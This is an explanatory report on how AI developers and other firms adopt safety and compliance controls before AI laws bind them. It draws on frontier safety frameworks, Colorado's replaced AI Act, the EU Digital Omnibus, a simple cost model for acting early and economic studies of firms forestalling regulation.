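# How organizations set AI safety practices in anticipation of regulation

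## What it means to comply with a rule that does not exist yet

Before releasing a large AI model it has trained, a company must decide which dangerous abilities to test for, how closely to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), and whom to tell, and how fast, if something goes wrong. For a company selling in the United States and Europe in late 2026, the law only partly settles these questions. Some states have passed laws that do not yet apply, members of Congress have put forward competing proposals, and the European Union has rules in force but no official technical standards for meeting them. The company will probably want to release its model before all of this is resolved, so it guesses what the law will require and designs some of its controls accordingly.

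In anticipatory compliance, an organization adopts controls because it expects a rule that does not yet bind it. Many companies did this before the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in 2018. Anticipatory compliance differs from ordinary compliance, where the rule already binds and a lawyer can look up what it requires. It also differs from safety work that a company does for its own sake and would continue even if it expected no rule. A control counts as anticipatory compliance if, without the prospect of a rule, the company would have adopted it later, in another form, or not at all.

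### Frontier developers and their frameworks

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers need a more precise threshold, so they use the amount of computation used in training. California's law starts at 10^26 operations, and the EU's stricter rules for general-purpose models generally start at 10^25.

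A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, covers four kinds of risk: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage.

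For most of these risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability. A model at the second tier for biological and chemical weapons can meaningfully help a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, make a known threat. A model at the third tier can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can run the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a human. Before deployment, staff run tests that measure these abilities indirectly. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but none proves that it has, so OpenAI adds evidence from outside evaluators and from experts who try to draw out dangerous behavior. It then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company commits not to deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down. The framework gives no figure for that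 level, which leaves the company considerable discretion over what counts as acceptable.

Frameworks like this began as soft law, meaning pledges, codes and standards that set expectations but that no court or agency enforces directly. OpenAI's text draws on other soft law: the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency; ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organization; and a proposal for "Responsible Scaling Policies" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers sign it to show that they meet a law that binds them anyway. California now fines large developers that break their own frameworks, so those frameworks are no longer purely soft law there.

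### Why the motives look alike from outside

OpenAI encrypts its model weights, logs access to them and uses controls such as approval by more than one person. A company that cared only about money would do the same, since the weights are worth a great deal to competitors. So would a company worried about criminals misusing a stolen model, or one responding to California's requirement that large developers publicly describe their weight security. An outsider would see the same controls in each case.

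Asking the people involved why a company adopted a safety practice gives only limited evidence of its motives. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, most of them based on interviews. More than 120 of the studies mention that work on responsible AI often loses out to other development. Practitioners frequently respond by citing regulatory risk, because managers who won't fund this work for ethical reasons may fund it to stay in a regulated market. Employees with ethical motives therefore have good reason to give legal ones. In public, companies have reason to cite safety even if they are worried about fines, because it sounds better. A company may also be forestalling, which means regulating itself to make a public rule less likely or weaker, and few companies would announce that.

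We can sometimes infer from a document's wording which parts were written because of a rule. When OpenAI released the newer of its two frameworks, OpenAI (2026) explained that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new one applies relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. The new framework has a heading for harmful manipulation, which is on the EU code's list of risks but not California's. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Since OpenAI does not yet know how to assess this risk, it probably included the heading because a rule lists it, but that tells us little about the rest of the document.

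Timing is a poorer clue. OpenAI released the framework the day the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, the state's frontier AI bill. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* described the framework as expressly designed to fit the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. But in the framework, OpenAI names only California's and the EU's laws as ones it must meet, and California's had applied since January. The framework is therefore ordinary compliance for California and at most anticipatory for New York and Illinois.

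### Four states of a missing rule

A rule can be missing in four ways, and they leave a company with quite different things to work from.

Companies sometimes prepare for a rule whose text nobody has proposed. US companies were close to this position in early 2026, when they were anticipating a comprehensive federal AI statute. In Bloomberg Government's *In-House Counsel Must Rethink AI Playbook Before Regulators Do* (2026), Dorna Moini, who runs a company selling AI tools for legal work, advised corporate lawyers to build on the NIST framework because a federal standard "will almost certainly reference NIST". Moini cited no bill and based this guess on what other lawmakers had done. Colorado's AI law at the time, for example, presumed that a company following a recognized framework had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise. The guess is sensible, though Moini's company gains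 when legal departments adopt AI.

Companies can read a pending bill, but they do not know whether it will pass or in what form. The FRONTIER Act is the main AI example. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported its introduction in July 2026, with proposals including audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That same month, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that goes much further and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A developer preparing for the House bill would hire auditors and set up a reporting channel. To prepare for the Senate draft, it would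 also need a case for each release that could persuade officials not to block it.

There is usually a grace period between a law's adoption and the date it starts to apply. Illinois's SB 315 is now law, and from January 1, 2028 it will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks and the law's procedures. Developers know the text and the date, so they can start keeping the records an auditor will need. But they cannot know whether a federal law will pre-empt, or override, the state law before the audits begin.

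A law can apply before the standards or guidance for meeting it exist. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the European Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write standards for these models. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but even full compliance with the code does not bring a presumption of conformity. Only an official standard does, which means that a company that follows the standard counts as meeting the law.

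Rules do not always move forward through these states. In 2026 EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late.

Evidence from one of these situations may not apply to another. Before the GDPR applied, companies had a final text, a fixed date and a published scale of fines, so their behavior shows how firms prepare for a rule they can read. It is weaker evidence of how firms respond to a pending bill, because they can also lobby against the bill, wait for it to fail, or adopt controls in the hope that legislators will copy them. When nobody has proposed a rule, companies choose what to pledge, so a good record of keeping the pledges may mean only that they promised what they were already doing. Where a law applies without standards, companies can be fined but still have a say in how the law is interpreted.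 The review by Deng and colleagues supports the general point that expected rules can shape budgets, roles and policies before anyone enforces them. However, it treats existing laws such as the GDPR and forthcoming ones such as the EU AI Act as similar sources of pressure, so it does not show how much the effect varies between these situations.

### What companies read, and who reads it

Comparing successive drafts of a bill can help developers judge which requirements are likely to last. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors spent seven weeks reworking a discussion draft after hearing from interested groups. They narrowed its federal pre-emption of state laws and sharpened its provisions on auditing and reporting. A developer following the process could conclude that audits were likely to stay in the bill and that state laws were now more likely to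 survive it.

Companies also look to other jurisdictions. Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were moving the country toward a common baseline while the federal government built a national standard. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, so the forecast is partly advocacy. It also becomes somewhat more likely to come true if other developers believe it and prepare for it.

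Officials' remarks are also evidence of what future rules will require. In a report from a conference in Dublin, IAPP (2025), the professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, relayed comments by Kilian Gross, a European Commission official. Gross had indicated that the Commission would first try to simplify how companies implement the AI Act, and might consider changing the Act if that was not enough. EU legislators amended the Act the following year. Companies that took the remark as a hint of delay were right about the high-risk rules, but the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI on schedule.

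Companies can also draw on habits they formed while complying with older laws. At the same conference, Niamh Donnelly, co-founder of the Irish robotics company Akara, said that the long history of health care regulation had given its compliance team a strong baseline. Akara's hospital-cleaning robot uses an infrared camera instead of an ordinary one to protect people's privacy. Emma Redmond, an in-house lawyer at OpenAI, thought that companies used to the GDPR were better prepared to comply with the AI Act.

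A regulator's questions during enforcement are the most direct signal of what it expects to find. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have drafted their documentation already, and to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Mätzler had found supervision before August "very cooperative", but any provider that had taken this as permission to wait was now behind.

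Inside the company, much of this reading falls to lawyers. Ronan Davy, an in-house lawyer at Anthropic, told the Dublin audience that a compliance program built for the first day would keep changing, and that no uniform way of building a compliance team had emerged. Redmond wanted a working relationship with regulators to learn how they interpreted the rules. At OpenAI, the people who may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* include the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The legal department oversees the process, including the decision on which updates are required. That arrangement could matter a good deal, because a security chief is likely to read a draft law for what the company must build, while a lawyer is likely to look for what it must be able to show.

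Very little research examines how organizations turn draft laws into controls. Deng and colleagues call for more studies of legal, policy and compliance staff, and of frontier developers in particular. For now, outsiders learn how frontier developers do this mainly from what the developers choose to disclose.

### Two expectations about the result

One expectation is convergence. Developers read the same bills, borrow from the same standards and study each other's frameworks, so they may settle on much the same safeguards before any law compels them to. The rival expectation is symbolic compliance, which critics call theater, in which policies, offices or documents signal compliance without changing the conduct they describe. When a rule is vague or unfinished, a document is often the easiest evidence of effort for a company to produce. Deng and colleagues point to Lauren Edelman's work on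 US antidiscrimination law, under which employers set up personnel procedures that could become detached from real reform. They suspect that something similar may already be starting in AI.

Both expectations can hold at once, because developers' documents can converge without their practices converging. If ten developers publish nearly identical frameworks and then release models as they would have anyway, their documents have converged, but each company shows decoupling, a gap between formal policy and daily practice. Similar texts are therefore evidence only of convergence in documents. Evidence of convergence in practice would be several developers running comparable tests at comparable points in a model's development, and delaying or restricting releases because of the results. That evidence would be stronger if the tests continued after legislators postponed the rule that had prompted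 them.

Signs of symbolic compliance would include risk thresholds that move whenever a model gets close to them, or safety staff who write their assessment after managers have set the launch date. New budgets and job titles don't distinguish symbolic from substantive compliance. Neither does OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a model whose risk is above the acceptable level, at least until a model fails the assessment and outsiders can see what the company does.

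## Deciding whether to act early or wait

A company that builds a safety control for an expected law usually cannot recover the money. If its engineers spend six months on software that produces the impact assessments a bill would require, and the bill fails, the company will struggle to sell that software. A company that waits keeps its money and learns more about what the law will require. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open the option value of waiting. It is large when a company cannot recover its spending, the rule is very uncertain, and the uncertainty is likely to clear up soon.

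A company that waits may later have to pay for rushed work, hold back a product or risk a fine. Some work, such as logging what a model does, cannot be done afterward. The usual conclusion is that while a rule is uncertain, a company should delay spending it cannot recover, unless acting late would cost much more.

### A simple test

How much more is "much more"? The test below is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it shows which facts matter. It uses six quantities:

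- C is the cost of building the control now.
- L is the cost of building it late, once the rule is certain, including any rush, delay or fines.
- R is the cost of redoing all of the early work if none of it fits the final rule.
- m is the share of the early work that does fit.
- b is the benefit the company gets from having the control early, whether or not a rule arrives.
- p is the chance that the rule arrives.

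A company that waits pays L if the rule arrives and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is pL. A company that acts early pays C and gains b whatever happens. If the rule arrives, it must also redo the part that does not fit, which costs (1 − m)R. Its expected cost is therefore C − b + p(1 − m)R. Acting early is cheaper when this is less than pL, which rearranges to:

p > (C − b) / (L − (1 − m)R)

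This works only if L is greater than (1 − m)R. Otherwise, repairing the early work costs at least as much as building the control late, and the expected rule gives the company no reason to start now.

Suppose a control costs $4 million now or $10 million late, and reworking all of it to fit the rule would cost $6 million. If half of the early work fits, rework costs $3 million, so acting early avoids $7 million in later spending if the rule arrives. If the control has no other use, the company should act early only if it thinks the rule has more than a 57% chance of arriving (4 divided by 7). If the control is worth $2 million to the company whether or not the rule arrives, the threshold falls to 29% (2 divided by 7).

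The threshold depends heavily on how well the company can guess the rule's content. If early work has no other benefit, the threshold is 43% when nine-tenths of that work would fit the rule and 87% when only one-tenth would. The threshold depends just as much on the penalty for being late. If building late cost $7 million instead of $10 million, the threshold would be 100%, so the company should wait until the rule is certain.

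Companies can often do better by splitting a project up. In the example, suppose half of the work would fit any plausible rule and the other half suits only one bill. Each half costs $2 million to build now, $5 million to build late and $3 million to redo. The first half is worth building now if the rule has more than a 40% chance of being adopted, and the second only if adoption is certain. A company that put the chance at 50% would reject the whole project, even though the first half was worth building. If the $2 million benefit all comes from the first half, that half pays for itself even without a rule.

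Keeping logs and test records and setting up incident procedures generally makes sense before a law passes. Almost any AI law will require a company to show what it tested and what it found, and to report serious failures. Whatever the law says, engineers also need logs to trace faults, and a company with a dangerous malfunction needs to know who can shut the system down. Adopting a control early is riskier when it depends on a bill's exact wording. Examples include an assessment in a prescribed format, a risk threshold copied from one draft, or a contract with a kind of auditor that only one proposal would recognize.

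The test leaves out two things that matter for AI. It treats the chance of a rule as fixed, while a company engaged in forestalling acts early partly to reduce that chance. The test also counts only benefits to the company, but a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon mainly protects people who have never dealt with the model's developer. A company that follows the test will therefore build such safeguards later than would be best for everyone, unless the prospect of lawsuits or a damaged reputation gives it enough reason to build them sooner.

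### How companies have chosen in practice

Acting early is hard to justify for power stations, because they are expensive and difficult to convert to other uses. In *Regulatory Uncertainty*, Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) studied companies that made up 80% of Germany's power generation industry. These companies faced uncertainty about the EU's emissions trading scheme, which makes power producers hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. The uncertainty was high and fell in sudden steps, much as it does when legislators rewrite an AI bill. The companies did not necessarily postpone their investments, even though the value of keeping their options open would suggest waiting.

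Hoffmann and colleagues traced this to three motives: companies wanted to secure resources that would help them compete, use complementary resources, and relieve pressure from the institutions around them. All three fit the test above. If competitors may take a scarce resource first, a company stands to lose more by waiting, so L is higher. Complementary resources raise b because a company that already has them can get more out of an investment. Relief from outside pressure also raises b. An AI developer would be acting on the first motive if it hired specialists in testing for dangerous abilities before a law led all its competitors to seek them too.

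The study also found that companies could invest both to relieve pressure and to build useful resources. So a company that complies symbolically, for the sake of appearances, can still end up with something that works. But this case study covers only one industry, and it explains why companies invested early without showing that they were right to.

In AI, most of the evidence is about how employees get funding for safety work. The review by Deng and colleagues found that citing expected rules is particularly effective in organizations that already have legal and compliance departments, where legal risk gets attention and resources. Startups have more trouble supporting responsible AI work of any kind because they are under pressure to survive. Two companies could therefore agree on a bill's chances of passing and still act a year apart because only one has legal and compliance departments.

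Some practitioners also try to improve their guess about the final rule. In one study in the review, practitioners had worked with policy experts, including people involved in drafting the EU AI Act, to make their responsible AI tools match the coming requirements. In another, researchers designed an impact assessment template with developers and compliance specialists. Users praised it for matching the Act and fitting into their existing development work. In terms of the test, both groups were raising m, which can take much less work than building the whole control and hoping it matches the final rule.

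A budget does not guarantee a working control, however. In finance, hiring and health care, where privacy and antidiscrimination laws already apply, the review found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave it systematic support or people with the right expertise. Only two of the review's studies ran controlled experiments. The studies are good evidence that practitioners find expected regulation useful in budget arguments, but they do not show how much money it brings in or how much sooner the money arrives.

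### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act shows what can happen to companies that prepare for a law after it has passed. The act covered AI tools that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters, but not catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a post by the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

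The Act was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and legislators instead moved the date to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 while a legal challenge was pending. On May 14, less than seven weeks before the new date, Polis signed a replacement. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted that the 2024 Act would therefore never take effect.

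The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" decisions about a person's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the broad duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but still imposes transparency, disclosure and recordkeeping duties. Another law firm's comparison of the two laws, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, lists risk-management programs among the dropped requirements.

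The two texts let us work out which early preparations kept their legal use, though not how much companies had spent on them.

| Early preparation | Use under the 2027 law |
|---|---|
| Annual impact assessments | No longer a requirement |
| Risk-management program | No longer a requirement, but possible evidence of reasonable care |
| Inventory of AI tools | Not a requirement, but helps a company work out which decisions need notices |
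| Version numbers and change logs | Part of the records that companies must keep for at least three years |
| Notices to consumers | A requirement before the decision, with a fuller explanation within 30 days if the outcome is bad for the consumer |
| Human review of decisions | A requirement when a consumer asks after a bad outcome, if commercially reasonable |

Companies that had put their money into assessments lost the most. The old Act presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the Act's requirements, and it treated frameworks such as NIST's as a benchmark for the risk-management program. The new law removed the duty of care, so that presumption no longer has any value. The assessments may still be useful, because companies remain liable under existing antidiscrimination law, and complying with the new law is no defense. An assessment can reveal a biased hiring tool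 before an applicant sues. The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), expected businesses to keep using governance frameworks to show reasonable care.

Companies that had built records and review procedures kept more of what they had built, though they may need to improve it. The new law requires a reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and to have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. Simply confirming the output is not enough, so a company that had assigned a clerk to approve automated rejections would still have to build a review procedure that meets these requirements.

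The new law also gives companies some reason to wait. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company notice of a violation and 60 days to fix it, if a fix seems possible, before going to court. This reduces the risk of being late with a simple requirement, such as posting a notice on a website. It helps much less if a company kept no records, because 60 days is not enough to recover information that nobody saved. The attorney general can also skip the 60 days for knowing or repeated violations, so deliberately waiting for a warning is risky.

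The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day it takes effect, on what companies must disclose after a bad outcome and how consumers can seek correction and review. Until those rules are out, it makes sense for a company to record which system version influenced which decision and what kinds of personal data it used, and to leave the wording of the letter to the consumer until last. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law itself.

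### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems but kept most of the requirements. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU product safety law, such as machinery.

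Companies learned of the new deadline very late. The law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reported that the Council of the EU gave its final approval on June 29 and that the official text appeared on July 24. That was nine days before the old deadline. A company that needed a year to prepare had to commit most of its money while the old deadline was still law.

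According to the regulation's preamble, compliance became more burdensome than legislators expected because of delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities and the system for checking that products conform. The European Commission had originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools, but the final law sets fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but the duties could begin before the standards are ready, as they did for general-purpose models.

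Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the amendments to the Act were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only bought time. Raposo meant this as a criticism, because Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but it is fairly good news for companies that prepared early. Their work on requirements that have barely changed will still fit. The law firm Steptoe also found that the amendments kept the Act's core requirements. However, if Raposo is right that the underlying problem remains, legislators may come back to it, so companies should be cautious about treating the present text as final.

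Some companies lost more by preparing early. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, which can determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. AI meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer qualifies, so a manufacturer that had prepared such a feature for the high-risk rules may not have to follow them. Legislators also extended a simpler quality management system from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, so a medium-sized company that had already built the full version did more than it needed to.

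For everyone else, the main loss was paying too soon. If the company in the earlier example has a cost of capital of 8% a year, spending the $4 million for its control 16 months early costs about $430,000, plus the upkeep of a control that no law yet requires. The company may also have to rework the control once the official standards appear. In return, it gets 16 more months to use the control and find its faults. This loss is much smaller than that of building something for a requirement that legislators then delete.

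The postponement was also narrower than the headlines might suggest. Steptoe stressed that it did not suspend the existing bans or the obligations for general-purpose models, and that the transparency duties would mostly still apply from August 2026. A frontier developer that slowed its preparations because of the Omnibus would have misread it. Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers of systems not intended for this must have reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A company that had already built good output filters for its own reasons was therefore partly prepared, even if it had not predicted the rule.

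One provision directly supports early compliance by letting providers process sensitive data to find and correct bias. A provider may need such data to check whether a system is biased against people of a particular ethnicity, for example. EU law normally restricts this processing, so without the permission, a provider trying to comply early with one law could break another. The Omnibus preamble explains that the permission should already be available so that providers can prepare for the high-risk rules.

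Colorado and the EU both postponed their AI rules after the text was final and the date was set. A company in a grace period therefore cannot be certain that a rule will take effect on time. But these two cases were selected because their dates moved, so they cannot be used to estimate how often delays happen. The GDPR applied on schedule, and companies that had left their changes to the last minute got no extra time.

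### If AI makes compliance cheaper

Another argument for waiting is that AI may soon do much of the compliance work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that future AI systems will be able to evaluate other AI systems, compile the results into transparency reports, monitor for safety incidents and notify regulators. They call this automated compliance. They generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that falling compliance costs would ease the tradeoff between regulating too early and regulating too late.

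The argument is addressed to lawmakers, but it also applies to a company deciding when to build. If automation cuts the later costs, L and R, by 30%, the threshold in the first example rises from 57% to 82%, so the company should wait unless it is quite confident that the rule is coming. The effect depends on compliance becoming cheaper than it is today. If current AI tools cut the cost of building now by the same 30%, the threshold goes back to 57%.

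O'Keefe and Frazier propose that legislators write "automatability triggers" into AI laws, so that a law takes effect only when AI tools can largely automate compliance with it. This would protect companies from paying for compliance while it is still expensive, but it could make planning harder because companies would have to forecast AI progress instead of working toward a fixed date. They also propose that regulators accept the proper use of automated compliance tools as evidence of compliance, which would give companies more reason to install the tools before they had to.

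O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Automation will probably reduce administrative costs more. They cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on tasks related to regulation, and AI could plausibly take over much of this work. Better reporting software does not reduce the cost of holding back a model that failed a safety test, because it does not make the model safe to release. The legal scholar Paul Ohm has argued that AI will push compliance costs close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain.

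Easier paperwork also strengthens the case for keeping records now. When Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin in 2028, an AI system may be able to assemble a year of evidence for the auditor in an afternoon, but only if the developer saved its test results and incident reports throughout the year.

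## Acting early to prevent or weaken a rule

The prospect of preventing a rule can make early action worthwhile for a company that would otherwise wait. Suppose the company in the earlier example thinks the rule has a 50% chance of being adopted. Its expected cost is $5 million if it waits and $5.5 million if it builds the control now, so waiting is cheaper. If building early would cut the chance of a rule to 20%, the expected cost of acting early falls to $4.6 million, and building early becomes cheaper. But a single company can rarely reduce the chance that much, and if it does, its competitors also avoid the rule without paying anything. Acting early to prevent a rule therefore tends to work better for a whole industry than for one company.

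### A model of forestalling

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a working paper that the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000, modeled an industry whose factories pollute. Its consumers want cheap products but also dislike the pollution. The model has three stages:

1. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none.
2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, they pay a fixed cost to inform themselves and organize. They and the firms then lobby against each other over how much more the law will require.
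3. Firms choose how much to produce, and their total output sets the price. Cutting pollution (abatement) raises their costs.

Total abatement is Z = V + M, where V is voluntary and M is mandatory. Consumers' lobbying raises M and firms' lobbying lowers it. If U is the value consumers get from a given level of abatement and c is what organizing and lobbying would cost them, they stay out of politics when:

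U(V) ≥ U(V + M) − c

Getting a law passed is expensive for consumers, so firms can prevent one with voluntary measures weaker than the law would require, as long as those measures leave consumers as well off as the law would after that expense.

Suppose that if firms did nothing, consumers could win a law requiring 10 units of abatement, each worth $1 million to them. Each unit costs firms $0.5 million, and fighting the law costs them another $0.5 million. Each unit that firms abate voluntarily raises the total abatement consumers could win through politics by 0.2 units, because a law would add to what firms had already done.

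| Consumers' cost of organizing and lobbying | Voluntary abatement needed to keep them out | What firms do | Consumers' net gain | Their net gain if firms could not act first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 11.25 units | Nothing; they fight the law | $9 million | $9 million |
| $2 million | 10 units | Cut 10 units | $10 million | $8 million |
| $4 million | 7.5 units | Cut 7.5 units | $7.5 million | $6 million |
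| $10 million | None | Nothing | $0 | $0 |

If organizing politically would cost consumers $10 million, they never do it, so firms have no reason to act. If it would cost only $1 million, firms would have to spend about $5.6 million to keep consumers from organizing, but only $5.5 million to fight the law and then obey it. Forestalling the law is worthwhile for firms only when the cost of organizing is in between, and in that range they do less as the cost rises. The range doesn't always have a lower limit, however. Maxwell and colleagues found that if lobbying itself is expensive enough, firms may forestall a law even when organizing costs consumers nothing.

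In the $4 million case, both firms and consumers gain. Firms spend $3.75 million instead of $5.5 million. Consumers get less abatement than the law would have required, but they save more in political costs than they lose from the lower abatement. The paper argues more generally that voluntary abatement strengthens consumers' position, because they could now win more total abatement with less lobbying. If consumers still choose not to fight, they must be better off than if firms had done nothing and consumers had fought for a law. The proof requires that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works.

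This also means that consumers can lose when organizing becomes easier. In the table, when consumers' organizing costs drop from $2 million to $1 million, firms stop trying to forestall a rule, so consumers' net gain falls from $10 million to $9 million. For this reason, the economists doubted that governments should always subsidize consumer groups.

"Better off" here means better off than under the law that lobbying would have produced. Maxwell and colleagues show that this law would be too weak, because consumers as a group lobby too little. Each consumer bears the full cost of their lobbying but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Self-regulation can leave abatement even further below the best level for society.

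### Whether the assumptions hold

In the model, voluntary abatement is binding. For example, a company might build a cleaner process into its factory or sell an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. Maxwell and colleagues note that a nonbinding measure has no strategic effect, because consumers would expect firms to drop it once the threat of a law had passed. An AI developer's heavy spending on secure data centers is fairly hard to reverse, but a developer can publish a framework and rewrite it the next year, even if California can fine the developer for breaking the current version.

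Consumers in the model can also see how much abatement has taken place. They may be able to judge the total from, say, the air over Los Angeles, without measuring each firm's emissions. Outsiders have no equivalent way to judge precautions against rare AI catastrophes, because a year without one looks the same whether developers tested their models carefully or were lucky.

The model also leaves out the harm from delay. In a later model, presented in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay matters more for a technology that changes as fast as AI, because a law passed two years late may have to cover much more capable models.

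### Toxic chemicals in US states

If the model is right, firms should cut pollution more where they face a greater threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on 17 toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992. Total emissions fell by 40%, although, according to the paper, no regulation required the reduction. A 1986 federal law had made manufacturers report their releases, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the figures in June 1989. Campaigners could then find out much more easily who was polluting, which in the model increases the threat of regulation.

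The economists measured the threat in each state by membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which averaged a little over two members per thousand residents. Environmentalists may choose to live in cleaner states, so the economists used the membership predicted from other facts about each state, such as its education levels and voting. For each additional member per thousand residents, emissions per dollar of goods shipped were lower by about 5% of the average rate.

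This supports the model, but the effect is small compared with the overall decline. With membership and the other factors held constant, emissions per dollar still fell each year by about 9% of the average. The threat of regulation may have been rising everywhere once the figures were public, as the economists suggest, but firms may also have found cleaner technology or worried about their investors. According to research cited in the paper, companies lost stock value on the day the first figures came out, and those with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. The state comparison also has a weakness. If well-educated states simply had newer factories, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to conservation groups.

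In 1991, the EPA asked companies to cut these 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It offered publicity and some technical help but set no penalties. From 1991 to 1994, emissions of the 17 chemicals fell by 42%, while those of other reported chemicals fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues think the program may have signaled that regulation was coming, but the publicity and help could also explain some of the gap.

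Even if the threat of regulation did cause the cuts, we can't tell from these data whether the cuts prevented any laws. That depends on how people who want regulation react when companies act first.

### Why breadth mattered more than depth

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary efforts by companies reduce support for strict regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. The researchers asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then described a voluntary effort by companies and asked again. The effort could be deep (70% recycled content in plastic containers) or shallow (30%), and broad (every company in the industry took part) or narrow (half of them did). Relatively modest efforts made all three groups less likely to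 want strict regulation, especially when every company joined.

The researchers also ran simulations of how often supporters of regulation would prevail. Malhotra (2019) reported the results in a summary for Stanford's business school. Without self-regulation, supporters prevailed in 68% of cases. When self-regulation was broad and deep, the figure fell to 4%, but when it was broad and shallow it still fell to 16%. So an industry could get about four-fifths of the political benefit with less than half the recycled content. Deep efforts by only part of the industry barely helped. (The summary calls these "deep and shallow", presumably a slip for deep and narrow.)

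Malhotra suggests that breadth may matter more because only an effort that includes everyone is a true substitute for a law. If half the companies stay out, people who want the problem solved still need a law to reach that half. Depth is probably also harder to judge. Most people can see that half an industry hasn't joined, but they may have little idea whether 30% recycled content is a lot.

Consumers in the model of Maxwell and colleagues know what voluntary abatement is worth to them, so they accept it only if it leaves them better off. If real people respond mainly to how many companies have signed up, they may give up a law that was worth fighting for, and forestalling it would then not benefit both sides. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" and that outside bodies may need to audit companies and tell the public what they find.

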